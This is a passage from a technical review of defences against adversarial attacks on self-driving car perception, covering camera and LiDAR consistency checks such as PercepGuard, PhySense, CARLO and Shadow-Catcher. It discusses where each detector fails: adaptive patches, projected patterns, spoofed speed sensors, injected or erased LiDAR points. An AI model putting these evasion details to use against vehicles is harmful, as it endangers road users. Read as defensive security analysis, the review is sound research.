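According to Nakka and Salzmann, this happens because most pairs of patches in a locally attacked image are statistically similar to pairs from a clean one. That explanation fits the cases where only a few per cent of the labels are wrong. It fits PSANet less well, where a rectangle in the centre led to wrong labels on 60% of the image and the AUC was still only 0.65. The heavy overlap between patches may be part of the reason. Usually both patches in a pair contain the altered area or neither does, and when both do, they can easily be wrong in the same way.

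Neither group used an attack designed to defeat the check, so the claim that it resists adaptive attacks still rests on its designers' own attempt to defeat it. But the local attacks matter more in practice, because someone who wants to fool a passing car can put a sticker on a wall far more easily than alter every pixel the camera records. Such an attack can get past the patch check even if the attacker has never heard of it.

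Both groups proposed alternatives. Nakka and Salzmann's detector checks the network's internal activity for values that are unusual for the assigned label. It had an AUC of at least 0.87 on all the local attacks but, unlike the patch check, must be trained on examples of attacked images. Lis and colleagues used a second network to generate a street scene from the label map and compared it with the camera image, since wrong labels produce a scene that looks wrong. This takes one pass through each network instead of 50 comparisons, and its AUC on whole-image attacks was also between 0.90 and 1.00.

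A version of the painting method can also locate unfamiliar objects, such as lost cargo or animals on the road, which the tests of the patch check did not cover. It found them better than methods based on the model's uncertainty, but still raised some false alarms. It can miss an animal that the segmentation model has labelled as a person, though this is fairly harmless because the car still has an obstacle on its map.

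### Predicting a frame from earlier ones

Much of the same team then applied the comparison to neighbouring video frames in *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019). The detector estimates the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one, then shifts the earlier frame's pixels along that flow to create a "pseudo frame", a rough forecast of what the camera should now be recording. The perception model processes both the real frame and the pseudo frame, and the detector raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. It can repeat this with up to five earlier frames and combine the results.

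If the attacker altered only the current frame, the pseudo frame consists of clean pixels and should give normal labels. If the attacker altered the earlier frame too, shifting its pixels tends to break up noise that depended on their exact positions. The detector also adds a little random error to the flow to make the pseudo frame harder for an attacker to predict.

For segmentation, the AUC was 1.00 in every test, whether or not the earlier frames were also attacked. It was between 0.97 and 1.00 for object detection, and between 0.98 and 1.00 for a model that estimates people's body positions. The method also tolerated poor forecasts in segmentation, where it still detected every attack after added random error more than tripled the usual difference between the pseudo frame and the real one.

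Stronger noise was harder to catch in object detection. With one earlier frame, the AUC was 0.98 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2 steps out of 255, but it fell to about 0.84 at 32 steps. Using five earlier frames raised the AUC at 32 steps to 0.95. Strong noise may survive pixel shifts better than faint noise.

The measure used for object detection compares the positions of the boxes but ignores their labels. An attack that changed a box's label from pedestrian to traffic cone without moving the box would still produce perfect agreement.

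According to *AdvIT*, detection rates stayed almost the same under a strong adaptive attack, and the check takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. The fastest checks can keep up with a camera that delivers 10 frames a second, but a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 12 metres before a 0.4-second check can raise the alarm.

The adaptive attack was limited. At each step it averaged over 30 random errors in the flow, which is a sound way to deal with randomness, but it tuned the noise in the current frame and treated the earlier frames as fixed. It could therefore influence the pseudo frame only by misleading the flow estimate. The main results also come from frames attacked independently of each other. An attacker who can coordinate the noise across several frames has a much easier task.

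With a printed pattern, an attacker doesn't have to coordinate changes across frames. A pattern stuck on the back of a van moves with the van, so optical flow puts it in the right place in the pseudo frame. The model can then make the same mistake on the pseudo frame and the real one, and the detector would treat the two results as consistent. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) demonstrates a fixed physical pattern of this general kind. Its effect changes with the viewing angle, so the estimated position of a vehicle shifts smoothly from frame to frame and causes unnecessary braking.

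An attacker can also disturb the flow estimate, since it comes from a learned network. *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) reports that small patches considerably disrupt flow networks with an encoder-decoder design, the type used in AdvIT, while classical methods and networks with a different design are less affected. A disturbed flow estimate would probably cause false alarms more often than it hid an attack, but an attacker might only want to make the car stop, which false alarms could do.

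### Learning consistency from three cameras

The checks so far compare labels or boxes, but some newer end-to-end driving systems may produce neither, because they turn sensor data directly into steering, throttle and braking. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses only the camera images and learns to recognise when they are consistent with each other.

AD² takes images from three cameras with overlapping views, at the current moment and one time step earlier. A small network compresses each image into 64 numbers. One transformer, a type of network that can relate every part of its input to every other part, compares the three cameras. Another compares the two time steps. A final layer then classifies the current images as normal or as one of three attacks:

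- Poltergeist uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture.
- SNAL adds faint noise that makes an object-detection model report objects that are not there.
- ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the image.

Tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, showed why detectors need to react quickly. Without attacks, the end-to-end system Transfuser had a perfect driving score of 100 on a busy 1.1-kilometre route. Its score fell to 0.13 with the Poltergeist attack on every frame, and to 36 with the attack on one frame in eleven, or about twice a second. Other attacks gave more erratic results, and some runs with heavy interference ended with a perfect score, so the individual figures are rough. But a detector that needs several bad frames in a row before it reacts would miss the intermittent attacks.

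Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another, all of which it classified correctly. AD² has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per example on a graphics processor, which adds almost nothing to the time a car needs to process a frame. CyberDet, an earlier detector, has 23.5 million parameters and takes 0.26 milliseconds.

The perfect score does not show that false alarms would be rare on real roads. The test had 1,780 normal examples, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.17% of normal inputs would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, that rate would produce about 120 false alarms an hour. All the normal examples also came from a single simulated route, without the dirt, glare and vibration that affect real cameras.

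AD² was also trained on the same three attacks used in the test. CyberDet, trained on the same data, was 98.1% accurate, so these attacks are fairly easy to recognise for a network trained on them. This makes it hard to tell how much the comparisons between cameras and time steps contributed. Two other detectors, trained only on normal images, caught all the blurred images, but their AUC for SNAL was 0.50, the same as guessing. The results don't show how AD² would handle a fourth kind of attack.

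Sahu and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack. They argue that such an attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which would be hard to produce amid the noise of a real street. Their argument is plausible for two of the attacks but does not apply to SNAL, which alters the digital image directly.

### Comparing an object detector with a segmentation model

A car that runs several perception models on the same image can also check them against each other. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares an object-detection model, which draws a box around each object, with an instance segmentation model, which traces each object's outline. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and their areas overlap enough, for example with an intersection over union above 50%.

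Suppose the detection model reports a objects, the segmentation model reports b, and m of them match. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of m/a and m/b, which simplifies to

C = 2m / (a + b).

With 10 boxes, 8 outlines and 7 matches, C is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack fills the detection model's output with 40 false boxes and only 2 match the 8 outlines, C is 4/48, or 0.08. The detector raises an alarm when C is below a threshold.

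For this to work, an attack must affect the two models differently. Xiao and colleagues found in 2018 that attacks on one segmentation network rarely worked on another, even when the two had the same design and differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. But Chen and colleagues found that attacks do carry over between models with the same kind of backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. One attack cut the accuracy score of the detection model it targeted from 30.2 to 0.18 out of 100, and that of a segmentation model with a similar backbone from 19.8 to 1.5.

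Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 BDD100K images and found that pairs of similar models made the best detectors. Similar models agree closely on normal images, and when an attack fools both of them, they report different numbers of false objects, with different sizes and labels. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, most were above 0.95, and the best pairs, which had similar designs, reached 0.999. Pairs that included the segmentation model Mask2Former did worse, partly because it reported many non-existent objects even on clean images.

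The attacks in these tests could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255. Weaker noise is harder to detect but does less damage. At 1 step, the detection model's accuracy fell only from 30.2 to 28.4.

An adaptive attacker tried to fool both models while making their outputs agree. For one pair, the average consistency score was 0.91 on clean images, 0.34 when the attacker only tried to fool both models, and 0.52 when the attacker also aimed for agreement. Both models were still almost useless under that last attack, with accuracy scores of 1.2 and 2.7. The lowest AUC was 0.95, a good result, but the detector's own designers again devised the attack. They made the models' preliminary outputs similar instead of targeting the final matches that determine the score, so a better attack may well exist, and they acknowledge that theirs could be improved.

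The two models together take up 350 megabytes and process 20 frames a second. In a car that already runs both, the only extra work is matching boxes to outlines. The check doesn't change the models' normal accuracy. RobustDet, which modifies a detection model to resist attacks, lowered accuracy on clean images from 30.2 to 19.8 and ran at 11 frames a second.

Chen and colleagues also tried the check on a real vehicle. They printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to fool the detection model and drove towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the detection model missed the sign while the segmentation model still found it, and the check logged an alarm. The check was not connected to the driving system, so the test did not show how the car would have responded.

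A hidden stop sign on an otherwise empty road is relatively easy to detect, because one missing object changes the score a lot. On a busy street, suppose both models would normally find the same 10 objects, and an attack hides one pedestrian from the detection model alone. Nine objects still match, so C is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the pair above averaged on clean images (0.91). If the attack hides the pedestrian from both models, C is exactly 1. A score for the whole image can therefore miss the most important error, much as the patch check missed local attacks. A detector could instead raise an alarm for any single box or outline without a match, but this would cause more false alarms, since the two models also disagree about some objects on clean images. Another option is to follow each object separately and check its whole track.

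## Tracked road users: comparing how an object moves with its label

A driverless car already tracks each object because it has to predict where the object will go next. A tracker links the boxes that the object-detection model draws around the same object in successive frames, and the resulting sequence is the object's track. Unlike a single frame, the track shows how long the object has been in view, whether its label has changed and how it moves across the picture.

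### Rules written by people

The simplest way to use a track is to write down things that real objects do not do. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, call such rules model assertions. Each is a short piece of code that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number, with 0 meaning that nothing looks wrong. They wrote four for traffic:

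- Flicker: an object should not vanish and return within T seconds.
- Appear: an object should not show up for less than T seconds.
- Multibox: three vehicle boxes should not overlap heavily.
- Agree: a vehicle found in the laser scan should overlap a box in the camera image.

The person writing the rule chooses T using knowledge of the application. Kang and colleagues suggest one second for television footage, which cuts often, and 30 seconds for a system that distinguishes walking from cycling.

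Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues checked 50 random alarms from each rule by hand. The perception model had made a mistake in 96% of the flicker alarms, 88% of the appear alarms, 98% of the agree alarms and all of the multibox alarms. In the remaining flicker and appear alarms, the error came from the step that links boxes into tracks. Some of the model's mistakes involved boxes around the 94th percentile for confidence, so a detector that relied on low confidence would have missed them.

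These percentages describe only the alarms, so they don't measure how many errors the rules missed. They also depend on how often the model errs. Three of the rules ran on a model trained on still photographs and applied to night-time street video, where it scored only 34.4 out of 100 for accuracy. With a better model, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

The flicker rule also needs frequent frames. Kang and colleagues could not use it on nuScenes, a driving dataset sampled twice a second, because a car at 30 metres a second moves 15 metres between frames. Even with fast video, the rule cannot raise an alarm until the object reappears, because the object might have left the picture. That is late for a car that has to brake, but early enough to help improve the model. Kang and colleagues retrained the street-video model on 1,000 frames, three quarters of which had triggered the flicker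 rule, and used software to fill in the missing boxes. The accuracy score rose to 49.9 without new human labelling.

They did not test the rules against attackers. An attacker could easily satisfy the flicker rule with a pattern that makes a model label a van "person" in every frame. To catch that error, a detector needs some information about how people and vans move.

### PercepGuard: predicting the class from the boxes

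This knowledge is hard to write as a rule. "People move more slowly than cars" does not work for a camera that is itself moving, because a parked car and a standing pedestrian both sweep across the picture. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, therefore trained a neural network to learn the patterns from driving footage. Their detector, PercepGuard, predicts an object's class from its boxes alone and uses no pixels from the image:

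1. For each new frame, describe the object's box with four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its height and its width.
2. Feed these to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps.
3. Convert the summary into a probability for each class and take the highest.
4. Once the track is long enough, raise an alarm if this class differs from the object-detection model's label.

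If b_i is the box in frame i and g_i is the summary after that frame, the network calculates

g_i = R(b_i, g_{i−1}),

where R is the same function at every step. Each new frame therefore needs only one small update, however long the track is.

Five frames were enough for a prediction, which Man and colleagues equate to 0.17 seconds for a 30-frame-a-second camera. However, their footage had only five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, an object moves a sixth as far between frames, and their tests do not show whether five frames would still be enough.

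PercepGuard uses only the boxes and the label, so it does not matter how the attacker produced the wrong label. A van carrying a printed pattern that gets past AdvIT still moves like a van. PercepGuard can also catch an attacker who displays a photograph of a person. Man and colleagues found that NIC, a detector that monitors a network's internal activity, could not catch this attack because a photograph of a real person produces no unusual activity.

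### A "person" at 40 miles an hour

Suppose an attacker mounts a screen on the back of a car, and the driverless car behind labels the screen "person". Braking hard in response could cause a crash on a fast road. Both cars are travelling at 40 miles an hour (17.9 metres a second), 30 metres apart, so the box around the "person" stays in the centre of the picture at a constant size.

A real person standing 30 metres ahead would produce a very different track. The height of a box is inversely proportional to the object's distance. A vehicle approaching at 40 miles an hour would be only 12 metres from the person after one second, so the box would be about 2.5 times as tall. If the person were walking away at 1.5 metres a second, it would still be 2.2 times as tall. The box would stay the same size only if the person were running away at 40 miles an hour. The recurrent network predicts "car"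 from the observed track, and PercepGuard raises an alarm because the label is "person".

A box that stays steady in the centre of the image can be a car ahead, or a person standing in front of the camera's own car while it is stopped at a crossing. The shape of the box helps tell them apart, since people are tall and narrow. But an attacker who knows about PercepGuard can design a pattern that also makes the model draw a tall, narrow box around the car ahead.

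Man and colleagues therefore also gave the network the speed of the camera's car and the object's velocity relative to that car for each frame. A tall, narrow bounding box that stays steady in the image is consistent with a pedestrian when the car is stopped, but not when it is moving at 40 miles an hour.

### Detection and false alarms

Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard on BDD100K footage with five classes: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. Without an attack, the network's class was wrong 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. In the CARLA simulator, with three classes, the false-alarm rate was 8%, and adding the two velocities did not lower it.

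The attacks tried to make the object-detection model label cars as people. The largest patch was 60 by 60 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, enough to cover most cars seen from behind in the footage. The adaptive attacker knew the parameters of both networks and tuned the patch to fool both. The rates below include only attacks that changed the object-detection model's label.

| Data and inputs | Attack | Detection rate |
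|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, boxes only | Unaware of PercepGuard, any patch size | 99.63–100% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Adaptive, 20-pixel patch | 98.74% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Adaptive, 60-pixel patch | 85.67% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Adaptive, pattern projected over more than half the image | 42.35% |
| Simulator, boxes and velocities | Adaptive, 60-pixel patch | 99.35% |
| Simulator, boxes and velocities | The same, plus a falsified laser scanner | 97.88% |
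| Simulator, boxes and velocities | The same patch, plus a falsified speed sensor | 85.26% |
| Simulator, boxes and velocities | The same patch, with both sensors falsified | 72.74% |
| Simulator, boxes and velocities | Adaptive, projected pattern | 96.91% |

The car's own speed is the more valuable of the two added inputs. The network can already infer relative velocity from how fast a box grows or shrinks, so an attacker gains little by falsifying the laser scanner's measurement of it. Falsifying the speed sensor's reading helps much more, but the attacker needs equipment within a few centimetres of the sensor. Because each added input gives an attacker something else to manipulate, one who controls all three sensors does better than one who attacks a network without the extra inputs.

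The velocities may not account for all of the rise from 85.67% to 99.35%. The lower figure comes from real footage with five classes, and the higher one from simulated footage with three. Man and colleagues do not report how a network using only boxes performs against the adaptive attack in the simulator, so easier data may account for part of the gain. Their abstract combines a 5% false-alarm rate with 99% detection of adaptive attacks, but the 5% comes from BDD100K and the 99% from the simulator, where the false-alarm rate was 8%. A network trained in the simulator and tested on real footage had a false-alarm rate of 17%.

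### Road tests

For the road tests, the team mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashboard camera. In other runs, a small projector in the following car cast images onto the truck. PercepGuard, which analysed the recordings afterwards, detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the monitor showed a picture of a person while both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

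With only 45 attacks, the true detection rate could be between about 85% and 99%. The tests were also fairly easy for PercepGuard. Because of the monitor's size, the optimised patterns corresponded to the 20-pixel patch, which rarely got past PercepGuard even in the digital tests. The team drove in a parking garage and on campus streets with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, so the tests did not reproduce the fast-road case.

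Man and colleagues estimate that the 60-pixel attack would need a 120-inch outdoor monitor costing around $40,000, and that a used projector bright enough for daylight would cost $375,000. A large printed sheet would be much cheaper, but their attack tunes a separate pattern for each frame, and a printed sheet can show only one. The tests don't show how well a single fixed pattern would work.

### Comparison with a check on single frames

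SCEME, an earlier detector, checks whether an object fits its surroundings in a single frame by comparing it with the other objects, the background and the scene as a whole. A kitchen sink among traffic signs would look suspicious, but a person in the middle of the road would not, because people cross roads. A single frame also does not show whether the camera's car is waiting for the person or driving at 40 miles an hour.

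Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with SCEME by combining SCEME's results for all the frames in a track. PercepGuard detected 98% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate, and it had a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than SCEME when they varied its threshold. SCEME's performance changed with the number of objects in the scene, while PercepGuard's stayed about the same because it needs only one moving object. The attacks in this comparison were not designed to evade either detector.

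An object's surroundings are more useful to a detector that follows them over time. Man and colleagues gave a recurrent network SCEME's description of each object's surroundings over five frames, instead of the object's bounding boxes. The network detected 98% of 200 attacked sequences, with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

### What a 5% false-alarm rate means on the road

If a car tracks 200 objects an hour and 5% of normal tracks raise an alarm, it gets 10 false alarms an hour, or one every six minutes. That is far fewer than the same rate per frame would produce, but still far too many if each alarm makes the car brake hard.

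The real number could be higher, because PercepGuard compares the class with the label at every new frame, so a track that ends in agreement may have caused an alarm earlier. Some alarms would be harmless, though, such as when the network takes a truck for a bus. Man and colleagues argue that broad categories are enough for safety, since cars, buses and trucks behave alike. Merging these classes should reduce false alarms, but they do not report by how much.

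They recommend reporting an anomaly to the software that plans how the car drives, and advise against telling that software to ignore the object. They did not test what the software should do next. If it relies on the label, it may brake for a person who does not exist, but if it relies on the motion, it may treat somebody on an electric scooter as a car. Whatever the object is, it is solid, so one reasonable fallback would be to slow down gently and leave more room until more frames arrive.

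### The traffic patterns behind the result

PercepGuard depends on regularities in where road users appear and how they move. In the BDD100K footage, the car ahead usually stays near the centre of the picture. Pedestrians are more often at the sides and drift outwards as the camera approaches. They appear on the right more often than the left because the footage comes from the United States, where the right-hand pavement is closer to the car. Man and colleagues advise against using the same network in Britain without further training. The camera must also stay at a fixed position and angle.

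Some ordinary scenes do not follow these patterns. In a traffic jam or car park, cars move at walking pace. When the car carrying the camera turns at a junction, a pedestrian on the pavement can move across the image much as a crossing car would. Man and colleagues suggest training separate networks for residential streets and highways, since the same kind of object moves differently in each.

In an outside re-test, *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested PercepGuard against their own set of attacks. They measured a detection rate of 95.9%, close to the original figures, but a much higher false-alarm rate of 23.3%. For the car that follows 200 objects an hour, that is about 47 false alarms an hour. PercepGuard often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles.

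Yu and colleagues give two explanations. The attacks had distorted the boxes used in training, which biased the network towards vehicles. Some tracks also had missing frames, so a cyclist seemed to jump ahead and so move as fast as a car. Frames can also go missing without an attack, for example when a passing van hides a cyclist. Yu and colleagues were presenting a competing detector, so their explanations call for some caution, but they are specific enough for others to check.

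### PhySense: adding size, texture and other road users

PhySense, the competing detector, uses more evidence. It first converts the flat boxes into three-dimensional ones, which give each object an estimated size, position and speed in metres. It then scores the possible labels for each object on four kinds of evidence:

- its physical size
- its surface texture, since metal and cloth look different close up
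- its behaviour, such as turning or changing lanes
- its interactions with other road users

The interactions are useful because other drivers respond to what an object really is. If a model labels a car "person", the car behind it will still match its speed and keep a normal following distance. PhySense combines all the evidence in a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels all the objects in a scene together, so one object's label can influence the labels of its neighbours. If a label differs from the one the object-detection model gave, PhySense raises an alarm and offers its own as a correction.

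PhySense detected more than 99% of attacks on each of three data sets and suggested the correct label for at least 98%. The false-alarm rate was about 5% on nuScenes and the simulated data, and zero on KITTI. Most mistakes were confusions between cars and trucks, which would seldom change how a driverless car should behave.

Yu and colleagues also removed each kind of evidence in turn and retrained the system. With all the evidence included, it corrected 98.3% of the wrong labels.

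| Evidence removed | Wrong labels corrected |
|---|---|
| Size | 70.2% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Interactions | 88.6% |

Size mattered more than movement. A patch can change a car's label, but the car is still over four metres long, and estimating its size does not require a long track. Checks based on "movement" may therefore succeed partly because of shape, which PercepGuard also receives through the height and width of each bounding box.

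Yu and colleagues used a trial-and-error search for their adaptive attacks, because parts of PhySense do not provide the signals that attackers normally use to tune a pattern. When the search targeted the texture and behaviour components, 12% of the resulting patterns got past PhySense at least once, compared with 7% when it targeted the final output. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search would probably do better. They designed PhySense and ran the attacks themselves, so the low success rates are weak evidence that it is a strong detector.

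The team also recorded 8.6 hours of driving in a Tesla Model 3, with attacks displayed on screens, printed on paper and projected. Performance dropped slightly, mainly because passing objects hid the target and disrupted the estimate of its shape. PhySense takes 0.037 seconds per input on average. In the simulator, this delay changed the car's path by less than 3 centimetres in each direction.

### Measuring the conflict between appearance and motion

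PercepGuard and PhySense compare two labels, which either match or do not. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) replaces this with a measure of how strongly appearance and motion disagree. One part of its network gives each class k a probability p_k based mainly on how the object looks, and another gives it a probability q_k based on how the object moves. The score is

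E = Σ (p_k − q_k) ln(p_k / q_k),

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the only classes are "car" and "person". If appearance gives "car" a probability of 95% and motion gives it 85%, E is 0.12. If appearance favours "person" at 70% and motion favours "car" at 70%, E is 0.68. The threshold is 0.2. Above it, the system discards the label based on appearance and uses the one based on motion.

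The network also separates an object's smooth overall movement from the jitter of its boxes. Most trackers treat jitter as noise, but attacks tend to increase it. Man and colleagues saw this on the road, where their adaptive patterns made the boxes bounce around, which made the patterns easier to detect. The 2026 system missed more attacks without the jitter and raised more false alarms without the smooth movement.

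On nuScenes, the system corrected 92.1% of wrong labels and took 19 milliseconds per frame, while PhySense corrected 86.5% and took 42 milliseconds. The PhySense paper had reported about 98% on the same dataset. PercepGuard also did worse in a competitor's test than in its original one, so the 92.1% may fall too when someone else measures it.

Three adaptive attacks lowered the correction rate. Smoothing the object's apparent movement reduced it to 78.6%, suppressing the jitter to 72.5%, and tuning the pattern directly against the score E to 72.4%. These attackers knew how the system worked but could not interfere with the tracker.

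The designers set the threshold to keep false alarms below 5%, so a car that tracks 200 objects an hour could still raise up to 10 false alarms. False alarms also have different consequences here, because they can replace a correct label with a wrong one. When a car that was not under attack braked sharply, its score briefly reached or slightly exceeded the threshold. Cyclists and pedestrians, the road users most easily injured, are harder for the check to judge because they move more erratically than buses and trucks, and their normal scores overlapped more with those of attacked objects.

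### Is it a universal defence?

Muller, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the principle "A Universal Defense Against Attacks on Autonomous Systems" in the subtitle of *Spatiotemporal Consistency*. Several of them also worked on PercepGuard.

The word is justified when it refers to the ways an attacker can produce a wrong label. PercepGuard detected printed-style patches, projections and ordinary photographs, and it worked with two object-detection models of different designs. The 2026 system corrected more than 71% of wrong labels even when its designers attached it to models it had not been trained with. Comparing an object's motion with its label can also expose some invented objects. In the road tests, the team displayed stop signs on the moving truck, and PercepGuard caught every one that the model recognised, because real stop signs don't move.

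It is not justified for attackers of every strength, since PercepGuard without speed data missed more than half of the adaptive attacks that used large projections. It also doesn't cover every goal an attacker might have. An attack that changes "car" to "truck" leaves little for a motion check to find, though that error may not matter much. Hiding an object is far more serious. If a pattern prevents the model from detecting a pedestrian, the model produces no boxes, so there is no track or label to compare.

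Man and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say it affects every existing consistency check that relies on a single type of sensor. The flicker rule can flag a pedestrian who disappears and comes back, but not one who was never detected. Man and colleagues suggest using a second type of sensor, such as a laser scanner, which may still register an obstacle missing from the camera model's output, unless the attacker has fooled both.

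## Laser scans and position signals: checking reports against physics

A pattern that makes a camera model label a van "person" does not change the distance a laser measures to the van. Many driverless cars therefore carry a LiDAR (light detection and ranging) unit, which scans the surroundings with laser pulses. But an attacker can use a laser to falsify those measurements, or a radio transmitter to falsify the satellite signals a car uses to find its position. Feeding a sensor false signals is called spoofing. Several detectors look for spoofing by checking sensor readings against simple physical facts, for example that a laser cannot measure the road behind a solid car.

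### How a scan can contain a car that is not there

A LiDAR fires a short pulse of infrared light and times the echo. If the echo takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, the distance to the surface is

d = ct / 2.

If a laser pulse's echo returns after 200 nanoseconds, the surface it hit is 30 metres away. The scanner repeats this measurement in thousands of directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surfaces around the car. An object-detection model then draws boxes around the cars, cyclists and pedestrians it detects in the point cloud.

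A basic LiDAR cannot distinguish its own echo from another pulse of the same wavelength. A false pulse that arrives 40 nanoseconds after firing registers as a surface 6 metres away, and enough such points together can look like a car. Attackers usually aim to make the victim's vehicle brake hard when there is no obstacle.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that 60 false points fooled three different object-detection models into detecting a car close ahead more than 80% of the time, although a real car there returns about 2,000 points. The models had learned from real traffic that a car partly hidden behind another returns few points, but not that something must be in front of the car to hide it.

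### Solid objects block the view

Sun and colleagues built a detector, CARLO, around this missing knowledge. It examines the wedge of space that a detected box covers, as seen from the LiDAR, and makes two checks:

1. Count the points behind the box and divide by all the points in the wedge. Accept the box if the share is clearly low and reject it if the share is clearly high.
2. For boxes in between, divide the inside of the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and trace the laser beams through them. Reject the box if too large a share of the cells is empty space that beams passed through.

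Suppose a wedge contains 2,000 points. If a real car fills it, perhaps 40 beams (2%) pass around the car or through its windows and hit something behind it. If an attacker has moved 60 points forward to imitate a car, the other 1,940 (97%) are still behind the box. The first check takes about 5 milliseconds per box and the second about 100, so CARLO runs the second only on doubtful cases and averages 8.5 milliseconds.

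On KITTI, a collection of drives recorded in Germany with a 64-beam LiDAR, CARLO cut the attack's average success rate to about 5.5%. At least 99.5% of its alarms were correct, but the team had added fake cars throughout the test data. On an ordinary road, where such attacks are rare, almost every alarm would be false. The object-detection models' accuracy on real cars stayed the same or rose slightly, which is better evidence that CARLO does little harm. CARLO had removed some of their ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed labelled as a car.

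The team also tried an adaptive attack meant to shrink the fake car's box so that less of it would be empty. The attack failed, but it could only move and turn the false points as a group, which hardly changes the size of the box. An attacker who could place each point separately might do better.

Shadow-Catcher, which Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, looks only at the space behind an object. A real object casts a "shadow" in the point cloud, an area of ground the laser cannot reach. If the LiDAR is mounted at height H, and an object of height h has its far side at distance d, the shadow's length is

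l = d × h / (H − h).

If the LiDAR is 2 metres above the ground, a car 1.5 metres tall whose far side is 8 metres away casts a shadow 24 metres long. An object reaching the LiDAR's height would cast an endless shadow, so the detector sets a maximum length. Hau and colleagues checked 607 objects in KITTI scans by hand and found shadows behind 98% of them.

Real shadows are rarely perfectly empty, so the detector gives each stray point a weight. The weight is highest for a point just behind the object on the shadow's centre line, and falls towards the far end and the sides:

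w = 0.5^(a/α) × 0.5^(b/α).

Here a is the point's distance along the shadow and b is its distance from the centre line towards the edge, both as fractions, and α sets how fast the weight falls. The detector averages the weights and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. With α set to 1, a lone point halfway along the centre line scores 0.61, and one in a far corner scores 0. The detector treats scores above 0.2 as suspicious.

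Because the score is an average, one false point in the right place can make a real pedestrian's shadow look suspicious. An attacker could use this to make the car dismiss the pedestrian, which is far worse than braking for an object that isn't there. Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second stage that looks for dense clusters of points. The ground behind a fake object is full of them, while 86% of real shadows had none. To make a real object look fake, an attacker would have needed at least 200 false points.

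Hau and colleagues tested 600 scans, each with a fake car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 metres ahead. The first stage detected 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. If errors were independent, a scan with five real objects would have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, though the second stage can correct some of these errors. The whole check takes 3 to 21 milliseconds per object.

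The method works only within about 10 metres. Each false point replaces a real one farther along the same beam, so a fake object made of enough points produces its own shadow. Close to the car, a 2-metre square of ground returns over 850 points, too many for an attacker limited to 200 to erase, but at 15 to 20 metres it returns fewer than 200. Hau and colleagues acknowledge that no defence of this kind would work if attackers could match the LiDAR's density. Researchers have since injected 4,200 points with lasers and 16,000 with electromagnetic interference.

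Neither detector was designed for objects that an attacker has erased. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports that CARLO caught none of the cars and pedestrians whose points the attack had fully removed. When some points remained, CARLO sometimes mistook the thinned-out real object for a fake and deleted it. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) reverse the shadow test. They search for empty areas on the ground and work out what must be casting them. This can find an object that the object-detection model has missed but that still blocks the laser.

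### Real objects have a past

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher judge each scan in isolation. A car that appears from nowhere 6 metres ahead is suspicious even if its shadow is perfect. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, built a detector called 3D-TC2 on this idea. PercepGuard compares an object's label with its track, whereas 3D-TC2 checks whether the object should be there at all:

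1. Run the object-detection model on the current scan.
2. Give the previous 20 scans to a second network, which forecasts the current scene as a grid seen from above. Each cell gets a label such as "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "background".
3. Lay the detected boxes over the grid.
4. Find the most common label among the cells in each box, and raise an alarm if it differs from the label on the box.

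A fake car that appears in only one scan is absent from the earlier scans, so the forecast should show background where its box is. In 362 scans from nuScenes, each with one fake object added, 3D-TC2 detected over 98% of the fake cars that had fooled the object-detection model, but only 47% to 57% of the fake pedestrians. For fake cyclists, the rate was 95% with one object-detection model and 46% with another. Even the 95% is doubtful, because the forecasting network correctly labelled at most 10% of the cells in real cyclists' boxes, which means the check will reject many real cyclists too.

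You et al. report a speed of 41 scans a second, or 24 milliseconds per scan, of which the check takes about 5. They took the networks' running times from the networks' original papers. The figure also assumes the faster of the two object-detection models, since the slower one alone takes 50 milliseconds.

### Surfaces persist point by point

All three of these detectors start from the object-detection model's boxes. If a box is loose or misplaced, they measure the wrong piece of space, and boxes tend to be worst for small objects. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, therefore work with the points directly:

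1. Take the last 10 scans and estimate how each point moved from one scan to the next.
2. Use those movements to carry all the old points forward to the present, and merge them into one dense cloud.
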